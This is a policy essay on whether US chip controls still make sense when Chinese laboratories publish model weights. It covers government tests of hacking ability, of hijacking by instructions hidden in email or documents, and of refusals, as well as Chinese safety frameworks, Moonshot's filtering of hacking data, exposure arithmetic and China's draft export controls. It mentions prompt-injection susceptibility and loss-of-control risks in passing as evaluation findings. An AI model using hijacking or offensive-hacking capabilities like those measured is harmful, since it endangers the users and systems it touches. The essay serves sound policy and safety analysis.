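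The suspicion has some basis. Gao and Huang quote an Axios source familiar with government discussions who described a push to highlight possible backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. They also quote Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, who said the exact measures might matter less than "the overall climate produced by regulatory uncertainty".

The government tests don't seem meant to cause alarm. The testers reported that K3 is far behind American models at hacking, and that GLM-5.2 is harder than other open-weight models to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document. AISI's comparison lists the benefits of open weights before the risks. CAISI might like to report an American lead, but ExploitBench and K3's weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory with enough hardware can rerun that part of the test and publish any different result.

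It can't do the same for CAISI's tests of refusals, because CAISI keeps the questions private. CAISI has good reasons for this, not least that a list of dangerous biology questions is itself sensitive, but readers have to trust the tester. A podcast by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, discusses both the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks". The complaint about closed benchmarks is more useful than Wang's because testers can address it, for example by letting a neutral body check their questions.

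CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, though the company could have answered some of these questions before US officials raised them.

### Warnings from Chinese safety bodies

Chinese safety bodies have also published concerns about open weights, which suggests that these worries are not mainly American politics. In September 2025, two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, issued version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. They were TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

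*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Its drafters were particularly concerned that a fault in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The second concern is close to that of the American and British testers. The drafters also warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

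For open-source models, the framework's only remedy is that developers and others should do more to assess how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The drafters also suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" to keep people in control of advanced AI in an emergency. Those could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but each person who has downloaded a model would have to activate the controls on their own copy. The framework isn't binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

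Official interest has grown since then. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that TC260 has set up an AI safety working group and that a state-backed testing institution has widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks. TC260's framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. That same month, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had brought up the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

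Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has tracked these risks across Chinese and foreign models since 2025. Its first report, covering 15 developers, found that open-weight models were broadly as capable and as safe as closed ones, although the strongest models were mostly closed. But open-weight models did notably worse in biology, where safeguards were generally poor. On one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of all the models tested refused more than four-fifths. Concordia tested the models as released, so its finding of roughly equal safety doesn't cover models whose weights users have altered.

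In July 2026, Concordia launched a second version of its monitor at the Shanghai conference where Xi had called for open source. By August the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Some of the rise may come from changes to the monitor, but the AISI and CAISI results point in the same direction.

### Moonshot's filter

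At least one Chinese developer now takes the danger seriously enough to limit its own model's hacking ability. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related text and practice exercises from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

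This kind of safeguard suits open weights better than refusals do, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned. But Moonshot's own figures show only a modest effect. K3.1 Pro fails about twice as often as the unfiltered version but still succeeds at four-fifths of the test, and it is better at hacking than K3. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The method may work better for biological weapons, since a model can be excellent at programming without any knowledge of virology.

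Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training. The filter therefore probably had little effect on what K3 had already learned, and K3 itself is still available to anyone.

Moonshot justified publishing the weights anyway by saying that open models let more organisations check and repair their own software, including old, neglected systems. It said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real limit that no law required Moonshot to announce, but the best closed models set the frontier. Two OpenAI models can now break into AISI's hardest simulated network, so Moonshot could publish a model nearly as capable and still stay within that limit.

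## Does open release weaken or strengthen the safety case for denial?

Some people who want to keep advanced chips from China for safety reasons want to give the leading American laboratories time to align their models. Others want to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, terrorists and other third parties. Still others want as few organisations as possible to be able to train a frontier model. Publishing model weights slightly reduces the time for alignment and hardly changes who can train a frontier model. It matters most for keeping capabilities from third parties, where it strengthens the reason for denying chips but also creates a way for denial to backfire.

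### Why leaders arrive first and others follow

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model how the performance a developer can get for a given sum rises over time. As chips get cheaper, the same money buys more computation, and as algorithms improve, the same computation produces a better model. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

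Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. Large laboratories have the biggest budgets, so they reach new capabilities first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals can reach them later, but by then the large laboratories have better models.

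The leader loses this advantage when performance hits a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending now brings little improvement and everyone else catches up. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts something similar for AI in general, because each extra dollar of compute brings less improvement, letting "meek" models, trained with modest resources, approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues also allow for diminishing returns, but note that large laboratories have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap.

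That convergence is hard to see at the moment. In December 2026, the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the newest Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the index's previous version, before Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests.

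In the 2023 model, a chip ban worsens f_h for the targeted country because each dollar buys fewer calculations there. Its laboratories still reach a given capability, but later.

Publishing weights has a much larger effect on everyone else. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls fourfold a year. A gang with $100,000 would have to wait five years to train its own. If a well-funded laboratory publishes such a model after six months, the gang can get it then and needs only the hardware to run it. So when a criminal gets a capability depends mostly on the budget of whichever laboratory is willing to publish, rather than on the criminal's own.

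### Time for alignment

An American laboratory can slow down for as long as no rival would overtake it. A rival's decision to publish its weights makes little difference to how long that is. A Chinese laboratory that kept its best model secret would be just as close behind, although published models help Chinese laboratories learn from one another. Publication also helps an American company decide how much of its lead to give up, because the company can test the rival's model and is less likely to be surprised by it.

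The bigger problem is that the American lead is short. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress and argues that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter now. But most estimates put China two to eight months behind, so the lead alone would provide less than a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long".

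Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has also modelled one of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It estimates the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A lead of several months could cover that delay, but not the slowdown Lifland wants.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lag is the wrong measure of how much the United States can slow its AI research. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On these figures, the American laboratory could keep pace with the Chinese one using less than a third of its compute for research,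 and use the rest for safety work or customers.

If Parrack is right, denial gains time for alignment mainly by preserving the US lead in compute. Open release of Chinese models doesn't reduce that lead, because Moonshot gets no chips when Americans download K3. The danger comes from transfers from the US to China. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods.

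Open models also help with alignment research, some of which requires access to the weights. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so it stays the same throughout an experiment. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but outsiders can study the internals of only the ones they can download.

This benefit does not depend on Chinese models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka rates it as equal to Fable 5, a closed model from June. That is strong enough for many experiments. Pilz and colleagues would rather have laboratories give vetted researchers controlled access to closed weights, which would keep much of the benefit without letting everyone download the model. But the laboratories would then choose who examines their work.

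### The pressure to hurry

Slowing down costs a company more money when it has cheap open rivals. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A closed laboratory can therefore charge high prices only for what open models can't yet do. Suppose an open model matches each closed model six months after the closed one is finished. If the laboratory starts selling at once, it has six months without a cheap equivalent, but if it first spends three months on tests, it has only three. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers relied heavily on distillation, because they can't learn from an American model before its release, so the delay would hold them back too.

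Without open release, Moonshot's shortage of chips would protect closed laboratories from much of this competition. But American cloud companies can host published models, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers launching products built on them. Open release therefore reduces the relief from competition that denial might otherwise give a careful company.

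This may not matter much, because the closest competitors are American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other if there were no Chinese models. In Qi's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are three points behind Fable 5.2, and Kimi is 18 points behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the hurry on a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Amodei's own company was winning. Amodei (2026) partly agrees, admitting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

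An article in Just Security warns that treating open-source AI as a form of national power could feed a "reckless arms race" in which governments push safety aside. Washington could add to that pressure if it takes this approach.

### Third parties and months of exposure

Open release matters most to people who want to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties. Because Chinese labs release their models openly, delaying the labs also delays criminals who would download those models. That strengthens the case for denial, unless the chip shortage also makes the labs more likely to release their models.

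An illustration shows how the two effects trade off. None of its numbers is an estimate. Defenders need A months, counted from the day a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, to make that capability much less harmful. Chinese laboratories match the closed model after L months with denial, and after L0 months without it. The probability that they then publish the capability is p with denial and p0 without it. If they do, people are exposed until the defenders finish. When A is longer than both lags, the expected exposure is

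- p(A − L) months with denial
- p0(A − L0) months without it

Suppose A is 12 months, L is 6 and L0 is 3. A release would then leave people exposed for six months with denial and nine without. If release is equally likely either way, denial cuts expected exposure by a third. If denial makes release more likely, it reduces expected exposure only when p/p0 is below 9/6, or 1.5. If the probability of release is 0.9 with denial (p) and 0.5 without (p0), the ratio is 1.8, and denial raises expected exposure from 4.5 months to 5.4.

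| Case (L = 6, L0 = 3) | A | p | p0 | Exposure with denial | Exposure without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial does not affect release | 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 months | 8.1 months |
| Denial makes release much likelier | 12 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Denial makes release a little likelier | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |
| The same, with slower defenders | 24 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10.8 months | 10.5 months |

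The last two rows differ only in how long defenders need. Three extra months remove much of the exposure if defenders are nearly ready, but make little difference if they need two years, in which case even a small rise in the chance of release outweighs the benefit of the delay. Denial is therefore a better tool against hacking, where companies can repair software fairly quickly, than against biological weapons, where defenders may need many years.

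Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' stronger models to help defenders, but warn that even an excellent protein model may not find an antidote to a poison that a slightly weaker model helped design.

The result changes again if someone else would publish the capability anyway. Suppose an American company is certain to release an equally dangerous model after nine months. A Chinese decision not to publish then only postpones the exposure. With p at 0.9 and p0 at 0.5, expected exposure becomes 5.7 months with denial and 6.0 without, so denial now helps slightly in a case where it did harm before. The more publishers there are, the less it matters whether chip controls make one country's laboratories more willing to publish. But the controls also achieve less, because they can't delay a release by a publisher that has all the chips it wants.

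### Evidence on the unknown quantities

Testers can estimate L, at least for models the public can use. The other quantities are much less certain, because nobody can observe L0 or p0 while the controls are in force, and past releases are only a rough guide to p.

The most useful evidence about L0 would show where Chinese capabilities come from. Besides smuggled chips and distillation, tilmanr and Schaeffer list training environments bought from American firms, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models to speed up research. If American companies stopped most distillation and the Chinese lag grew a lot, chips would explain less of the present progress than they seem to. The rule on rented compute also allows a comparison between laboratories that lose their foreign chips in 2027 and any that keep them through licences. If a laboratory that kept its chips fell behind at the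 same rate as the others, that would suggest L0 is close to L.

The record so far suggests that p, the chance that a laboratory publishes a particular dangerous capability, is high. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have expected Beijing to force a more closed system since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming". A developer might remove the capability before publishing a model, which would make p lower than the chance that the model is published. But Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect, so for hacking the difference is small at present.

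Evidence on p0 would have to come from Chinese labs with plenty of chips. If licensed H200s arrive in large numbers, outsiders can see whether the companies that get them still release their best models openly. Those companies might release less, since labs nearer the frontier tend to keep their best models closed.

Even so, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 looks large. Most of the reasons Chinese developers give for publishing, such as recruitment and reputation, would still apply if chips were plentiful. In the 12-month example, denial can't increase exposure if p0 is at least two-thirds, because p can't be more than 1. If denial gains only one month, with L0 at 5, that threshold rises to 0.86.

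### Who can train the next model

Open release weakens the safety case for denial least when the goal is to keep the number of organisations that can train frontier models small. Published weights let others run and adapt a model, but they still need their own compute to train its successor.

Another company could train K3 further, as Moonshot did to make K3.1 Pro, without paying for the expensive first stage of training. Open release therefore increases the number of organisations that can make a model somewhat better than the published one. They would still need a large cluster of chips to build a much larger model from scratch.

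Better methods help organisations with few chips less than one might expect. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes improvements that pay off mainly in large training runs from those that help at any scale. According to an Epoch AI article on the same distinction, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, makes training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while a technique called multi-query attention makes no difference to training. If the most valuable ideas work best in large runs, publishing them helps the owners of large clusters most.

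DeepSeek V3 shows how far a laboratory can get with a modest cluster. Its final training run took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to Epoch AI, which 2,000 chips could complete in about 58 days. A government would find it very hard to keep every group of 2,000 chips out of a country as large as China, but it has a better chance of keeping out the much larger numbers needed to train the next frontier model.

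Chips could matter even more once AI does much of the research on AI. Anyone who downloads a capable enough model will then have an automated researcher, but their compute will determine how many copies they can run and what experiments those copies can try. Qi thinks this kind of self-improvement may already be part of why American models have moved ahead again. Qi adds that American companies are trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces developers who are behind to rely on their own models, data and compute.

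Having few trainers would also make it easier to agree to slow down. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause probably works only while few actors have the relevant capability, and that a long pause gets harder to sustain because training keeps getting cheaper. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. That would make the controls a bargaining tool, and a permanent ban is not much use for bargaining. Open release matters little here, except that a pause in training would also delay whatever the laboratories would have published.

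### "Controls leak, therefore they are useless"

Chips reach Chinese companies through smuggling and rental, and those companies publish strong models. Chatham House argues that laboratories in rival countries are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing resources but says they did not stop DeepSeek, which is a fair objection to anyone who promised that they would. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, makes the smaller claim that good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use frontier AI (FDD 2025). Controls can do that even if Chinese companies still get some chips.

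In the illustration, a tight control lengthens the lag from three months to six. If leaks reduce that to four, and release is equally likely with or without the control, denial still cuts the nine months of exposure after a release by one month, which is a small benefit.

Leaks are more serious if denial encourages release. If p is 0.6 and p0 is 0.5, the tight control reduces expected exposure from 4.5 months to 3.6, but the leaky one increases it to 4.8. Something like this could happen if a laboratory rented enough chips abroad to train its models but still had too few to serve its customers. It would then have nearly its full speed and an extra reason to publish. So a leaky control can be worse than no control, but only when scarcity affects the decision to publish.

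How well chip controls limit the number of developers training models depends on how many chips are smuggled. A few thousand would be enough for another training run like DeepSeek V3's, but would hardly change a ninefold difference in national compute.

### "Models spread, therefore tighten"

Nobody can recall a published model, but this strengthens the safety case for denial only if tighter chip rules reduce exposure. The rules affect only later models, and they reduce exposure only if the added delay outweighs the added incentive to publish. Suppose expected exposure is the probability of release multiplied by the months that remain in a 12-month period after the lag. If new rules increase the lag from six months to seven and the probability of release from 0.7 to 0.9, expected exposure rises from 4.2 months to 4.5.

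The case for tightening chip controls is strong if chips are what limits the laboratories, the laboratories would publish anyway, and nobody else is about to release something equally dangerous. Just Security argues that tightening controls on American open models instead would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

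Some people also want tighter controls to keep America ahead in AI. According to another Just Security article, controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine who leads, because open releases spread innovation across every continent. This is a much stronger objection to using denial to stay ahead than to using it to protect hospitals and banks, where the whole purpose is to buy time.

Governments can also reduce exposure by helping defenders make repairs faster. In the formula p(A − L), cutting a month from A, the time defenders need, reduces exposure by the same amount as adding a month to L, the Chinese lag. Faster repairs also help against models from any country, and they don't give laboratories a new reason to publish their models.

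## China's own restrictions on releasing models

Chinese laboratories can publish their models' weights only as long as the Chinese government lets them. Webster writes that the government could certainly stop them, by law or by other means, and concludes that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may judge a later model differently. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, and in October two ministries published draft export controls on AI technology.

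### The July meetings

On 7 July, Reuters cited anonymous sources as saying that officials had met large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the previous month, in talks apparently led by the Ministry of Commerce (Trivium China, 2026, *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*). The talks covered both closed and open-source models, including unreleased ones (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*). The options went as far as barring public release (The Wire China, 2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

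Laboratory leaders who spoke to Alvin Wang Graylin around the time of the Shanghai conference that month said the government was not pressing them to close their weights. Both accounts could be true, because a ministry can ask companies how a restriction would affect them without telling them to stop publishing, and ByteDance already kept its main models closed. The leaders also had a reason to reassure foreign customers, who would hesitate to build on a model that might have no successor. But Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, almost three weeks after the Reuters report, so the talks had not led to a general ban by then.

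Trivium thinks Beijing saw Washington work with American companies to control the release of Mythos and wanted "a similar function". Beijing could want that power without intending to use it on every model.

### What the draft would control

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, which dates from 2001. Twenty-three of the technologies are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one, as the commerce ministry explained when it last revised the list in July 2025. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract.

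The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26. One of the prohibited technologies is the use of AI to generate and vary malicious code, which could help the code evade defences. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists two more: large models trained on China's "core data" (a legal category for the country's most sensitive information) and high-performance AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

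The restricted group includes AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also includes voiceprint recognition and the design of AI chips with stacked components. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told Global Times that the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that a model's ranking also matters, so the best Chinese open-weight models could well be in the restricted group.

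The ban on large models, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, depends on their training data, and the ban on agents depends on their intended users and performance. A model trained on ordinary web text could be very good at hacking and still fall outside both bans. The item on malicious code might cover it, but the ministry's spokesperson did not say whether that item applies to general models that can write such code or only to tools built for that purpose. The distinction matters because hacking skill mostly comes with general coding skill.

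For restricted models, the commerce ministry's test is whether the technology moves out of China. The ministry's spokesperson applied this test to the usual ways of selling AI abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Someone uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
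| The developer installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Foreigners use it through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model's technology |
| The developer puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model's technology |

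Publishing a model's weights for the first time would therefore count as an export. The ministry promises to issue the licence almost immediately (即报即出, roughly "file and it goes out"). Once the weights are published, the technology is in the public domain and the controls no longer apply. This quick licence is presumably available only for restricted technologies, since the catalogue bans exports of prohibited ones. If so, a developer could not lawfully publish a model from the prohibited group.

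Oddly, the draft would make it easier to release a restricted model worldwide than to supply it to one foreign customer. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install such a model privately for a Malaysian bank, but it would get a licence automatically if it published the model, and the bank could then download a copy. The ordinary licence would matter mainly for models that a company chooses not to publish, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max.

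The rules make sense if Beijing wants to encourage open source and stop companies from quietly transferring their best private technology. They are much less suited to keeping dangerous abilities from criminals, although the ministry gives this as one reason for them, warning of harm if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquire such technology. Issuing a licence as soon as a company files leaves little time to test a model, and the spokesperson did not mention any safety test for open releases.

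Even with an automatic licence, a developer would have to tell the government before publishing a restricted model, and officials could later replace automatic approval with a real review. The US government has no such power over American releases because its export rules exclude published weights. Chinese legal scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang have noticed this gap.

### Registration, and what has happened since

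A separate rule took effect on 16 October, before the ministries had received any comments on the draft. It requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register first on the commerce ministry's website until the revised catalogue comes into force. The rule covers selling the rights to a technology, licensing it for use abroad, and deals that give a foreigner control of its owner, including exports already under way. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price.

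Registration collects information, and the announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against risks. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

It is unclear how the rule applies to open releases. A permissive licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, which is one of the cases the rule describes, but the form has a field for the recipient, and published weights have no particular recipient. The rule evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model so far, on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement.

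The comment period ended on 15 November. There was no public sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the proposed bans and licences were not yet in force and the registration rule still applied.

Officials may have softened their plans between July and October. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported in late July that regulators were discussing how to stop foreign chipmakers from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. The October draft instead offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that send technology abroad to have chips made. Those companies were short of chips, and Beijing apparently did not want to cut them off from foreign factories.

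### A routine revision?

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country, region or company. Experts in the state press mostly agree. Ren Qing, a Beijing lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), says the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that the controls generally don't cover products made with the listed technologies, so China could keep selling solar panels while restricting some of the methods for making them.

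The ministries routinely revise the catalogue and have done so more often in recent years (2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025), but the new draft is unusually large. It would add 40 technologies, whereas the 2025 revision added one, changed one and removed three. More than half of the 40 are in a field where China had been promoting its openness.

Beijing is not shutting off the outflow of open models now, "but is making clear that it can", according to the summary of columnist Catherine Thorbecke's piece in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). The text of the draft fits this reading well. Automatic licences put little burden on developers today, and foreign governments now know that the free supply depends on permission. Beijing may not have intended the warning, though, since a government that only wanted to know what its companies were exporting could have written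 much the same rules.

In August, before the draft came out, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance development against security. Xi's speech in Shanghai had praised open source and called for control in consecutive points, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI had already committed the state to "equal emphasis" on development and security. Webster also warned against reading too much into Xi's words about open source, because the same phrase appeared in the 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed.

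Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a much more plausible trigger for a clampdown than political dissent, which people mention most often. The items in the October draft on malicious code and vulnerability searches support that view. Webster doubts that dissent would lead to a clampdown. Anyone using a downloaded model to organise protests in China would still have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

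Mark Witzke, the San Diego scholar, made a similar forecast in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026). He said that as Chinese models approached Mythos's level, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to publish. Z.ai may have reached that level in hacking by September, if the House chairmen's source is right, but Beijing did not stop releases. Either the officials tolerate more risk than Witzke expected, or they are moving slowly.

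A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that China can tolerate open releases because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a scale that would threaten its security. The engineer added that the one country with enough computing power, the United States, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for states but weaker for criminals, who can rent chips for a few days.

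### Three tiers

Cheung and Wang expect China to keep publishing most models and hold back a few. They base this partly on a discussion that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court hosted in May 2026. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. In principle, developers would not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

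By late July, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this idea to the public. The October draft has similar free, restricted and prohibited groups, but it is considerably less strict about the restricted group. Chen wanted a security assessment before companies published a frontier model, whereas the ministries propose an automatic licence.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would base the top tier on danger. Huang wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The American and British testers would recognise these concerns. But a strict reading of the rule on vulnerabilities would already bar the release of K3 and K3.1 Pro, since both can find and exploit flaws. To adopt the rule, Beijing would have to give up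 its best open models or set a threshold that only a much stronger model would cross.

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, predicts a more complete change. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, he writes that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary", and points to the July meetings. The meetings are weak evidence that it was always temporary, because the developers had recruitment and commercial reasons for publishing that had little to do with any state plan. Those reasons could also disappear without any action by Beijing, if a company came to earn more by keeping its best model closed.

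Trivium takes a middle view, expecting Beijing to press the advantage that its popular models give it "for as long as it can" while controlling releases more tightly. The tiered outcome looks most likely on present evidence, since the ministries have already drafted a version of it and the best Chinese open model came out while it was under discussion. It is harder to predict how much would end up in the top tier.

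### What dependent countries could lose

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights and considers what that would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. A CNAS index gives some idea of how many governments this concerns. It covers 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these projects are developing language models, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a consensusdrift newsletter by a co-author of the index. Of the 40 that disclose how, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both.

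Of the 40 projects, 23 depend at least partly on weights that someone else published. The figures combine Chinese, American and European models, so fewer than 23 would be affected if China restricted releases. Those projects would keep the models they had already downloaded and lose only later versions.

According to Lawfare, Ethiopia relied on a Chinese supplier for its telecoms network and needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain a stronger position. Changing models is easier than replacing a telephone network, but the case suggests that competition among Chinese companies protects buyers only while Beijing lets them compete freely. A Chinese export rule would apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alike.

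The draft also takes a first step towards favouring some countries over others. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization need for joint capacity building. Governments outside the organisation could still download any public model, but if Beijing later held back more models, membership might determine who got them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that receive open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would likewise have given easier access to countries that accepted American conditions.

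### Does Beijing contradict itself?

The day after Xi's speech, Tan (2026) wrote in *China wants the world to use its AI* that Beijing was promoting open models and training for other countries while tightening its hold on its most advanced technology. The October draft would restrict AI exports on national security grounds, although the ministry that wrote it has repeatedly accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

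China's answer is that every large economy controls some technology exports and it is following international practice. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade, also told Global Times that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing Chinese companies to hand over technology. By this argument, the catalogue prevents others from "cherry-picking" the best Chinese work. Chinese officials could add that the US started it. *Open or Closed*, an event description from the National Committee on US-China Relations, calls the June order on Anthropic's models the first time any government has treated a frontier model itself, rather than the chips beneath it, as a controlled item.

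Beijing complained that Washington overused security controls, which does not commit China to having none. As written, China's draft rules are milder than the American ones. They name no country, whereas the American chip rules single out China and a few others. They would also let foreigners use even restricted models through an API, while the June order cut off all foreign use of two closed American models.

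The restrictions are harder to reconcile with the broader language about public goods and a shared starting point for everyone. If it is unfair for a few American companies to decide who gets frontier AI, it is also unfair for a licensing office in Beijing to decide. The draft also weakens the commentators' claim that nobody can contain open technology. The ministries are trying to control models before anyone publishes them, which is the only time control is possible and is what American supporters of tighter controls recommend.

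The two governments now describe the danger in similar words. The ministry says it wants to prevent "improper diffusion" and is willing to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies publish, but Beijing could no longer easily dismiss a request to discuss such limits as an American excuse for monopoly.

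### If the weights stopped coming

If China stopped open releases entirely, it would lose most of its argument that its models promote inclusion. Weights already released would remain useful, but poorer countries would have to rent newer Chinese models much as they rent American ones. Editorial writers could no longer say that China's advances belonged to everyone, though they could still say that the chip controls had failed to stop Chinese laboratories near the frontier from making them.

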